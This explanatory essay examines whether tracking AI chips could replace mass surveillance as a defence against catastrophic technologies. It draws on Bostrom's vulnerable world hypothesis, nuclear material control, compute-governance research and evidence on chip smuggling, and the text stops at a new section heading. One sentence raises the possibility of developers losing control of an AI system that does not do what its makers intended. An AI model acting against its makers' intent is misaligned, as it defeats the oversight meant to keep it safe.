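# Governing AI Hardware Instead of People: Chip Controls as an Alternative to Mass Surveillance

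## Why does the vulnerable-world argument lead to watching everyone?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, proposed that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger than it is today. Part of his case concerns technologies that would let almost anyone cause mass death. He argues that states could protect themselves against these technologies only by watching everybody closely enough to stop an attack before it happened.

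Artificial intelligence might be one of these technologies, but some people who work on AI policy think it could be governed without mass surveillance. The most capable AI systems depend on large numbers of specialised chips, which few companies make and few organisations own in quantity. A government could therefore track the chips instead of people. Whether that would work depends on what the surveillance in Bostrom's argument is meant to achieve.

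### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom puts down to luck, since nobody was choosing with much care.

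His main illustration is a counterfactual history called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. In the counterfactual, a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery are enough. Nobody could have ruled this out before anyone had done the physics.

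If Szilard keeps quiet, other physicists will stumble on the same idea, and if he explains why they should stop publishing, he spreads it. Even if he persuades the US government to ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories, banned physicists guess at the reason, employees let things slip, and scientists abroad find the method independently. If the government then confiscates glass and batteries, fragments of glass remain for decades, and some of them reach nihilists, extortionists and people who are just curious. Cities are destroyed, and the state turns to informants, police raids and summary executions for possession. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version, and in the pessimistic one, order collapses altogether.

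The physicist Michael Nielsen points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that energy is not what makes nuclear weapons expensive. A kilotonne of explosive yield is a little over 4 trillion joules, or roughly US$50,000 of wholesale electricity. The barrier is the need for fissile material, a fact about physics that people discovered after they had started looking.

### The conditions and the types

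Under Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, if technological development continues, people will acquire capabilities that make devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, which is 1.2 billion people today, or a fall in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Both thresholds are well short of extinction, but the death threshold is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu, as a share of population.

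The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the present world order, and it has three features. First, states have limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. Second, global governance is limited, so nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, people's motives vary. Most care a good deal about money, status and comfort, but a very few would act to destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

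"Easy nukes" is Bostrom's example of a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the residual, the people who would use it to cause mass destruction, makes devastation extremely likely. The more destructive a technology is, the less easy it has to be to qualify. A hydrogen bomb that anyone can build at the kitchen sink qualifies because hundreds of people would each destroy a city without coordinating. A crude bomb that takes five semi-skilled people a year to build probably does not, but a pathogen that takes the same team a year does if one release can kill billions.

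The other types involve different people. In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors with ordinary motives have strong incentives to do something catastrophic. Bostrom's example is a Cold War in which a nuclear first strike was safe for whoever launched it, so each side had reason to fire out of fear of the other. In a Type-2b vulnerability, huge numbers of people each do a little damage, as they would if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon than it is. Type-0 covers accidents, such as a physics experiment with an unsuspected and fatal side effect.

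Only Type-1 leads directly to universal surveillance. A state can fine polluters after the fact, and it matters little if a few escape. In the first-strike case, the dangerous parties are governments. Bostrom suspects that better domestic surveillance could make that danger worse, because tight control of a population has historically helped states tax, conscript and fight.

### Why the other remedies fall short

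Bostrom lists four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restrict technological development, change what people want, build extremely effective preventive policing, or build effective global governance. He thinks the first two can help but cannot be general solutions.

Halting all technological development would require ending almost all inventive activity everywhere. Bostrom considers that unrealistic, and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does favour narrower limits. He thinks nobody should work on cheaper ways of enriching uranium, and that funders should push protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. These measures gain time, but they do not help for long if destroying things stays easier than protecting them.

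Secrecy fails for the reasons Szilard encountered, and also because a single leak is enough. If each of 500 scientists who know a secret has an independent 1 per cent chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is over 99 per cent. Bostrom regards censorship as a stopgap. He considers restricting materials an excellent measure against some threats, but useless where the ingredients are already widely available.

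Deterrence works by threatening something the attacker values more than the attack. Even certain arrest would not deter members of the apocalyptic residual, who have already accepted that they may be caught or killed, and the arrest would come after the city was destroyed. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would be more than 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people.

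Societies could try to shrink the group instead, through persuasion or better care, but Bostrom estimates that halving it would cut the Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows beforehand how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with a given black ball. It might be one, a hundred or ten thousand. If each order of magnitude is about equally likely, the chance that the group is big enough grows with the logarithm of its size. The base-10 logarithm of 8,000 is about 3.9 and that of 4,000 is about 3.6, so removing 4,000 of 8,000 would-be destroyers removes around 8 per cent of the risk.

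That leaves policing and global governance, and Bostrom thinks the world might need both against a Type-1 threat. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, one state that declined to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else. He compares such a state to a failed state that harbours terrorists, even if it declines to monitor them out of respect for a constitutional right to privacy.

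### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what very intensive preventive policing might look like, Bostrom describes a system he calls the High-tech Panopticon, and he gives its parts deliberately Orwellian names. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing. When the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors of their own. Encrypting a home computer would not hide what someone does on it, since the tag's cameras record the keyboard and the screen. Bostrom also includes privacy protections, such as automatic blurring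 of bodies and faces.

His cost figure is a supposition, though people often repeat it as an estimate. If the yearly cost per person fell to around US$140, he writes, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, US$140 each comes to about US$1.08 trillion. World GDP that year was about US$88 trillion at market exchange rates, so the share would be 1.2 per cent. Adjusted for purchasing power, GDP was above US$130 trillion, so the share would be roughly 0.8 per cent. Market rates seem the better guide for cameras and servers, which countries buy from one another, and purchasing power the better one for the wages of local officers. "Less than 1 per cent" therefore slightly understates the share, but not by enough to matter to the argument.

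The error rate matters much more. With 8,000 real plotters among 8 billion people, even a very accurate alarm mostly flags the innocent:

| Innocent people wrongly flagged | Total flagged in error | Innocents per real plotter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 | 1 |

Bostrom imagines that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. As the middle row shows, that ratio would require an alarm that wrongly flags only one innocent person in 10,000 and misses no plotters. Missing nobody is the harder requirement. In *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), a shorter restatement of the argument, Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe concede that if a technology were destructive and easy enough, letting even one person slip through would be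 unacceptable. A system that caught 99.9 per cent of 8,000 plotters would still miss eight, and tuning it to catch them would flag more innocent people.

The burden of false alarms also depends on how often the system checks people and what happens after it flags someone. One false flag per thousand people per day is 8 million a day worldwide. If each flag only requires an officer to watch a video for ten minutes, about 170,000 officers on eight-hour shifts could review them all. Jailing everyone flagged would be more than any society could bear for a week. In the panopticon Bostrom describes, a human reviews the alarm before anyone is arrested. Jailing people on the alarm alone is closer to his separate scenario of preemptive incarceration, where a state without full monitoring locks people up on weak indicators.

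Finally, a government cannot build a monitoring system of this kind overnight, while a dangerous discovery might go from a journal article to a popular blog in days. Waiting until the threat is visible could therefore be too late. Bostrom considers building the system early and leaving it mostly switched off, but he acknowledges that this creates "turnkey totalitarianism", which is a risk even if the full system is never used.

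### What Bostrom does and does not endorse

Critics often describe Bostrom as an advocate of the panopticon, and his paper gives them some grounds. Its opening list of policy implications states that a general capacity to deal with Type-1 inventions would require ubiquitous, real-time, worldwide surveillance. But this is a claim about what a certain goal would require. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, adding only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. He says it provides a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. He does not judge whether that reason outweighs the reasons against, which he mostly leaves out of the paper. Bostrom and van der Merwe take the same position and suggest that governments start with partial measures, such as tighter oversight of biological research.

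He made the point more bluntly to Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper. *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor* quotes him as saying that "this paper doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". The article says he spoke at the TED2019 conference the previous week, and that talk was on 17 April, so the remark dates from late April 2019. *Global Policy* printed the paper about half a year later, in its November issue, so some readers are wrong to take the remark for a later retreat. In the talk itself, transcribed on the subtitling site Amara, he had already stressed the "huge downsides" and "massive risks" of both mass surveillance and global governance.

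Bostrom therefore argues only that if the urn holds a Type-1 black ball whose ingredients are widely available, civilisation will need something close to universal monitoring to survive it. One can accept this and still oppose the monitoring, either because such a ball seems unlikely or because the monitoring seems as bad as the catastrophe it would prevent.

### Objections

Very few people want to destroy a city. Attacks that are already feasible remain rare, which suggests that would-be destroyers are scarce or incompetent, or that ordinary police work is better than it looks. Bostrom can grant most of this. Incompetence protects people only while the task is hard, and a Type-1 technology makes it easy by definition. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons, so the intent is real. But Bostrom's figure of one in a million is a guess, and nobody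 has measured the actual proportion. At one in a billion, the residual is eight people. If each of them destroyed a city, the deaths would fall far short of 1.2 billion, but if each could release a pathogen that kills billions, they would easily pass that threshold. The rarer such people are, the more Bostrom's case depends on weapons with global reach.

The size of the residual may also depend on how governments behave. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply in the same journal, Milan Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule itself produces people who want everything to end. He names the effect after the astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who watches Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If Ćirković is right, universal surveillance under a repressive government would enlarge the group it is meant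 to catch. It seems plausible that repression enlarges the residual, but his main illustration is a fictional character, so the strength of the effect is unknown. Bostrom says little about what leads people to join the residual.

Ćirković also thinks that the urn is a poor model of invention. Engineers build on neighbouring technologies, so researchers could map the space of possible inventions, find the black balls and avoid them. Nielsen's thought experiment suggests that some would be hard to recognise in advance. He describes a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and deserts of magnesium dust, each grain under a thin inert coating. Fire there is practically unknown, and the inhabitants would think it absurd that a blaze could consume the whole surface until they understood the chemistry, at which point starting one would be trivial. A good map of the black balls would also be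 dangerous if it were not kept secure. Mapping looks worthwhile for dangers that people already half understand, but much weaker as a guarantee.

A more hopeful objection is that defences will keep up. Cheap vaccines and better masks might blunt an engineered pandemic without mass surveillance, and in the TED conversation Bostrom himself allowed that the urn may hold "golden balls" that protect against black ones. Some optimists conclude that faster invention is safer because it shortens the time between a danger appearing and a defence against it. But an attacker has to release a pathogen only once, in one place, while a vaccine has to reach nearly everyone. Markets also undersupply protection, as Nielsen notes, because safety is largely a public good. He calls the optimistic view the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds roughly that even under today's weak governance, no capability is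 likely to make the end of civilisation near-inevitable. Whether our world is friendly or vulnerable is an empirical question, and nobody has good evidence on it.

The objection that seems hardest to answer is that the watchers are a catastrophic risk too. Bostrom accepts that total surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let followers of one ideology impose it on everyone, and that a world government would be a single point of failure. In a 2023 interview with UnHerd, a British online magazine, he also counted a global surveillance dystopia that nobody could ever overthrow as a possible existential catastrophe. His 2019 definition of devastation covers deaths and lost GDP, so a permanent tyranny with a healthy economy would not count. It could count under the stricter existential-risk version of the hypothesis, which Bostrom mentions but sets aside.

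Bostrom suggests that designers could split control of the surveillance system so that several independent parties must consent before anyone sees anything, and that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in panic. He also says that some extra risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting. But he admits that such safeguards might not work in practice. The choice is between technological catastrophe and totalitarianism, both of unknown probability, so a measure that reduced the risk of the first without raising the risk of the second would be valuable.

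### AI terms, and who the dangerous actors would be

Compute means the computing power for building and running AI systems, and also the chips that supply it. The unit of compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as multiplying two numbers. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need 10^11 seconds, more than 3,000 years, to complete a job of 10^26 FLOP. Twenty thousand such chips, working together at full efficiency, would finish in about two months.

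Developers build a model by training it. Their software feeds the model huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, until it performs well. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a question, is called inference. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, though serving millions of users takes a lot in total. The weights are a file that can be copied. When a developer publishes them, the model is open-weight, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it without permission.

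These distinctions matter because the dangers of AI do not all come from the same people. A lone attacker who wanted help making a pathogen would need to use a capable model but would have no reason to train one. That is a Type-1 worry, and the attacker could be anybody. Companies and states train the most capable systems, and the characteristic danger there is a race. Bostrom treats a race to build superintelligence as a real-world form of the Type-2a vulnerability, because the leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take greater risks. A developer could also lose control of a system that does not do what its makers intended. Bostrom also told UnHerd that a government could use AI to read its citizens' messages and work out what each of them thinks of the leader.

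Making everyone wear a freedom tag is meant to stop lone attackers, and would do little about a race between a handful of developers. But the race can also make lone attackers more dangerous. If a company publishes its model's weights, or a thief copies them, anyone who can run the model gains a capability that took a large organisation to build.

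## When can control of a physical input replace control of people?

Governments watch the plants that can produce plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so they don't have to monitor everyone to stop people building atomic bombs in their garages. People who want to govern AI by tracking chips reason the same way. If a dangerous act requires a physical input that few people hold, the state can watch those people and leave everyone else alone.

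This substitution argument should appeal to anyone worried about Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, because it does not depend on what people want. However many people are in that residual, they cannot carry out the act without the input, and the state does not need to know who they are.

### What the input must be like

Controlling an input cannot replace watching people if someone the state has no reason to watch can still carry out the act. The input therefore has to meet five conditions. It must be necessary, or the state will also have to look for people who do without it. It must be hard to substitute, because people who lose access to one material will try others. It must be hard to make, or attackers will produce their own where nobody is inspecting. It must be distinct from everyday goods, because tracking something found in every kitchen would mean monitoring every household. And it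 must be visible, through its size, price, radiation or power consumption, so that the official list of holders stays roughly accurate.

An input that meets all five conditions can serve as a chokepoint, meaning it comes from so few sources that whoever controls those sources controls its use.

Controlling a physical input also works better when misuse requires a large amount of it. A register that covered 99 per cent of the supply would give little protection against a substance that could kill a million people with a single gram. If misuse takes 20,000 units working together, a state can lose track of a few hundred and still be safe, provided that they do not all end up in the same hands.

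### Uranium

The argument for controlling a physical input instead of people is almost as old as the atomic bomb. In January 1946, Dean Acheson, then US Under Secretary of State, and his committee asked five consultants to work out how the world might control atomic energy. About seven weeks later, they delivered *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), by Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues. It is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, after Acheson and the consultants' chairman, David Lilienthal.

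The consultants first considered the obvious plan: countries would promise not to build bombs, and international inspectors would check. They unanimously rejected inspection as the only safeguard. Peaceful and military work on atomic energy share many of the same steps, so inspectors would have to look into nearly everything. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report includes an estimate that one nationally run diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check "individuals personally", whatever their rank, and keep track of where scientists, technologists and probably students worked. The consultants expected Americans to find this prying as obnoxious as anyone else would.

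The consultants became more hopeful once they had studied the physics and geology. Uranium is the only natural substance that can maintain a chain reaction, and it occurs in high concentrations only under special geological conditions. In 1946 it also had little commercial use. If bombs could be made from clay or iron, they wrote, protection would be "vastly more difficult". They proposed that an international agency own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium. Thorium cannot maintain a chain reaction by itself, but it can yield bomb material with enough uranium to start the process, so they included it as a safeguard against leaks.

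Under this plan, controlling the material would replace controlling people because no rival government would hold the material for its own purposes. If governments kept their own plants, inspectors would again have to check on students. The holders must therefore be few, and they must either have little reason to cheat or be supervised so closely that they cannot.

Governments never adopted the plan. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues describe the looser system that developed instead, which includes export controls, serial numbers, remote monitoring and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and Bostrom notes that no non-state group is believed ever to have had one. Sastry and colleagues partly credit the system for this limited spread, but acknowledge that North Korea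 got around it, partly through illegal supply networks. The difficulty of enrichment must also be a large part of the reason. Material control has worked far better against individuals than against determined governments.

The consultants also wrongly predicted that nobody would be able to reproduce the Sun's fusion reactions on Earth in the foreseeable future. The United States did it in a bomb test in 1952. Their case for controlling uranium still held because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off. Whether an input is necessary depends on what people currently know how to do, and the consultants claimed only that their scheme had a reasonable prospect of lasting a decade or two.

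### Glass, cocaine and Xanax

The ingredients of Bostrom's "easy nukes" may be necessary, but they fail the other tests. Nobody could eliminate metal, whose use Bostrom calls "almost synonymous with civilization". Glass and batteries are almost as common, so the state in his story ends up raiding homes and paying informants, the kind of surveillance that controlling materials might have replaced.

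Bostrom writes that restricting materials is "unavailing" when too many parts of the economy need the ingredients, or when the ingredients are already widespread by the time somebody discovers what they can do. He still recommends tracking key materials and equipment in biotechnology, and would rather have a few closely monitored companies synthesise DNA than let anyone buy a synthesis machine. But he warns that such measures protect against only some dangers, and perhaps only for a time.

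Scott Alexander points out in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the American ban on cocaine led to no-knock raids, stop-and-frisk searches and sniffer dogs at airports. Cocaine is easy to hide and many people want it, so enforcing the ban means searching people.

Alexander thinks that chip rules would resemble the rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Under Plan A, the proposal he is defending for the United States and China to regulate AI together, chip factories, their customers and data centres would register and accept inspections. Drug factories and pharmacies already do much the same, and few other people notice. The comparison is fair, but the medicine rules also keep records on individuals, because individuals take the pills. American pharmacists enter each sale of a controlled drug in a database that doctors across the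 state can consult. Chips may be easier to regulate without such records, since the powerful ones mostly go to data centres. An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts often use as a yardstick, costs US$40,000 by Alexander's figure, so people do not acquire one by accident.

### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, made the fullest early case for governing AI through its hardware. They argue that AI compute can be detected and measured, that people can be denied access to it, and that its supply chain is concentrated.

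Compute is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of chips, usually in one place, and a great deal of power. Twenty thousand H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, even before cooling, and newer sites are much bigger. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a photograph of an Amazon data-centre campus, rated at 960 megawatts, beside the nuclear plant that powers it, and both are easy to see. A government could put a data centre underground, though in 2024 Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden that way. Satellite pictures also do not show what the computers inside are doing, so a regulator needs the owner's records to find out. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that collecting these records raises privacy concerns.

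Compute is excludable because whoever has the chips can stop others from using them, if necessary by unplugging them. While one customer uses a chip's capacity, nobody else can use it. Compute is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips, and each chip model has a known speed, memory size and bandwidth.

Several steps in the AI chip supply chain each depend on very few companies. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, and Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors when Sastry and colleagues wrote. By comparison, they cite a finding that each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters have agreed to control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

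Data and algorithms are information, and that makes them much harder to control. A company can keep a dataset or a training method secret, but once someone publishes it, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and deleting the original changes nothing. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Nor can an inspector look at a building and tell which algorithm someone inside is using. Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs to AI, and the finished model, as follows:

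| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are judgements, but the "talent" column shows what the alternative to controlling compute would involve. A state that governed AI through its researchers would have to watch or restrict particular people. Sastry and colleagues think that privacy and freedom of association and thought rightly limit such measures, and they do not regard them as a serious option outside a few areas such as visas and research funding.

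These four properties concern how visible chips are and how hard they are to make. The claim that a dangerous capability requires many chips is separate and weaker. For about fifteen years, the most capable general models have tended to be the ones that used the most compute, so the claim is a reasonable assumption at the frontier. It does not hold for every dangerous capability. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, less than 0.5% of the estimate for GPT-4. Sastry and colleagues conclude that controls on compute suit risks from a few enormous general models, and that specialised models need other rules.

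AI chips are fairly distinct from everyday goods. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips were about 1 in 400,000 of all chips made in 2022. Most chips are tiny components of things like cars and washing machines, so the fairer comparison is with other advanced chips. AI chips were less than 1 per cent of those, and the AI boom has probably raised that share. Gaming computers contain chips related to the ones in data centres, and many of them could in principle be linked to train a model, though inefficiently.

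### Aguirre's claim

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) makes the boldest version of the argument in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his online essay *Keep the Future Human*. He proposes a worldwide ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, enforced by limits on compute. No model could use more than 10^27 FLOP in total or run at more than 10^20 FLOP per second. Together the limits would allow roughly 100,000 H100s to run at full speed for just under four months. He argues that the supply chain is so narrow that checking compliance would need the cooperation of only "a handful of large companies", not the "privacy-shattering surveillance" one might expect a global limit to need.

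Aguirre's reasoning is sound, but it covers only how to check compliance. If ASML, TSMC, Nvidia and a few other firms report what they sell and to whom, governments can learn where nearly all the important chips are without watching private citizens. He adds that monitoring could stop at usage readings and never touch anyone's data or models. But Washington and Beijing would first have to decide, each for its own reasons, that they did not want superintelligence, and then sign an agreement that each believed the other would keep. The limits are also aimed at developers who can afford 100,000 chips, so they would do little about a lone attacker using a copied model on modest hardware, the case that led Bostrom to universal surveillance.

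Aguirre concedes that limits on compute are far from a complete system for governing AI, because compute is only a proxy for capability, and capability only a proxy for risk. As chips get faster, a fixed limit will apply to smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps to single processors. If algorithms improve, regulators may have to lower the limit, or compute may stop mattering much and they will have to judge each model by what it can do. He cites a study in which the compute needed for a given level of image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year, and says a limit would not be useful for very long if the most capable systems followed the same trend. He also expects privacy objections however few companies the rules cover, and admits that at the national level the scheme looks a lot like nationalising computation.

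His concessions about hardware and algorithms weaken the claim more than he allows. Regulators can rely on the cooperation of a handful of companies only while dangerous systems need hardware that those companies supply to a modest number of large buyers. If a prohibited system could run on equipment owned by a university department or a hobbyist, regulators would need the cooperation of many more people, and some of the privacy-shattering surveillance might come back. How soon that could happen depends on how quickly the compute requirement falls.

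### Chips compared with uranium

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds that Sastry and colleagues mainly borrow the logic of controlling an input from nuclear governance, not its technical methods. This seems wise, since many of those methods would not work for chips. Uranium's radioactivity helps customs officers detect it and inspectors confirm what they have found, but a chip in a suitcase emits nothing unusual.

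In other ways, chips are easier to control. Manufacturers can build chips that work only for approved users, whereas enriched uranium works for whoever has it. Many phones already accept only approved operating systems, and owners can disable stolen ones remotely. Aguirre argues that similar locks, such as one that stops a chip unless a regulator keeps renewing its licence, would make AI chips far easier to control than uranium.

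Sastry and colleagues point out that a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, since it does the processing rather than being the material processed. Nuclear inspectors worry about "breakout time", the shortest time a state would need to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. A similar time could be calculated for AI. A training run that takes 20,000 chips about two months would take 2,000 of them more than a year and a half. A regulator that found the smaller cluster in its first year would still have time to act before the run finished.

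But a given bomb design needs the same amount of fissile material every year, whereas new AI chips do more operations per second and better methods need fewer operations. Even a completely accurate register of chips can therefore offer less protection every year. If chip speed and methods each improved by a factor of two, the 2,000 chips would need about five months.

Legitimate use is a bigger difference between uranium and AI chips. Power stations mostly use low-enriched uranium and bombs need highly enriched uranium, so the enrichment level gives inspectors some idea of the owner's purpose. The same H100s can run a customer-service chatbot, model the weather or train a prohibited system. The consultants of 1946 could propose that one agency own all the uranium partly because few businesses needed any. A similar agency for AI chips would have to take over the equipment of one of the world's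 largest industries. Regulators could instead work through the companies that rent out chips, much as they work through banks to police money laundering. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that this misses organisations that run chips on their own premises.

Nuclear weapons also have no counterpart to model weights. Someone who steals plans for a nuclear weapon still has to find the fissile material, whereas someone who downloads a model's weights has skipped training, the step that needed scarce chips.

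## How would controls on AI chips work, and whom would they observe?

After TSMC makes AI chips, other companies build them into servers. The servers may pass through a distributor and a reseller before they reach a data centre, whose owner may then rent them remotely to customers. A government can ask who has the chips at each step. The United States already does so at several steps, though mainly to keep advanced chips out of China, not to stop anyone building a dangerous model. Its experience is still the best evidence of how well a government can track chips.

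### From the factory to the buyer

The simplest control is for the manufacturer to count the chips it makes. The manufacturer gives each chip a serial number and, in recent data-centre designs, stores a secret cryptographic key in the circuits so that a computer elsewhere can recognise the chip. The count produces a list of serial numbers and first buyers, which are companies. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how employees used to track chips by hand, watching a production run, travelling with the goods and accounting for every sealed crate. That is expensive, open to abuse, and hardly practical for millions of chips.

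Chip sellers have to know who their buyers are. Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. A buyer counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent company has its headquarters there, so the restrictions also apply to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advises exporters and resellers to investigate their customers' corporate structure and headquarters. The people named in these investigations are mostly directors and shareholders.

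After the first sale, BIS often loses sight of the chips. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explained why to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The companies that design the chips are mostly American, but the chips are made abroad, where American police have little reach, and every resale on the way to the final user is another chance to divert them. BIS looks for diversion in trade and licensing data, intelligence reports, industry tips, companies' own admissions and occasional visits to foreign buyers. It does this with a small budget and outdated technology, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

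American authorities have also hidden location trackers in selected shipments they thought smugglers might divert. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes the Reuters report that revealed this. A tracker in a crate of servers follows the freight and stops being useful once someone unpacks the crate.

Ordinary business records can reveal a good deal about where chips go. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company filings to trace how restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) describes purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia and the ownership of a company that imported US$4.6 billion worth of chips. The investigators had no access to anyone's private communications.

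### How many chips go missing

Smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, by the estimate that Tavenner cites. It is not clear which unit this figure uses. It resembles two published estimates, one of which counts chips and the other H100-equivalents, which weight each chip by its speed:

| Estimate for 2024 and 2025 | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.09 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.59 million) |
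| ChinaTalk | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.01 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |

The ranges are 90 per cent intervals. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) made its estimates in two ways. The researchers first collected indictments and press reports about chips leaving legitimate channels, discounted them for false or exaggerated allegations, and scaled up the total on the assumption that only about a quarter of smuggling is discovered. They then multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each seems to sell. The first method gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000. Since nobody knows the detection rate, the agreement is only mildly reassuring.

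Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips supplied about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That is as much computing power as 33 clusters of 20,000 H100s each, and a register that missed so many chips could not rule out a secret training run. But the chips went to more than one place. Dealers told reporters of orders for 200 or 300 chips at a time, and occasionally 2,000.

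Two alleged schemes account for roughly 250,000 of the approximately 282,000 H100-equivalents in the list of known smuggling cases. One involves employees of the server maker Supermicro. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, of which Nvidia could find about 86,000. Courts have not yet tested most of these claims, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. The smallest case on the list involves a college student with six chips. If this pattern holds, governments trying to reduce smuggling should look harder at resellers and data-centre companies, and would gain little from watching the public.

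### Registers of large clusters

A register would show the current location of chips, whereas sales records show their intended destination. Anyone who owned more than a set amount of computing power would declare the site, the number and type of chips and the legal owner, and report any changes.

The United States had a small version under President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which told companies to report any cluster with a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The nearest current proposal is a clause in the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, that would let the Commerce Department record the location and user of every advanced chip that American companies export. The clause is optional, but Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems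 With the Chip Security Act* that it should be compulsory, because an international treaty would later need such records. The clause would also leave out every chip inside the United States, which has more of them than any other country.

Inspectors have to check the entries, but they do not need to see every chip. Suppose an owner declares 50,000 chips and 5 per cent of them have gone elsewhere. An inspector picks 60 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips. The chance that all 60 are there is 0.95^60, or about 4.6 per cent, so the inspector has about a 95 per cent chance of discovering the problem. The same visit would have only about a 6 per cent chance of uncovering a loss of 50 chips, but that is too few to train a leading model. The method works only if the owner cannot prepare for the visit, and Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, rightly objects that the Chip Security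 Act refers to "periodic" audits and does not require surprise ones.

### Reporting duties above a compute threshold

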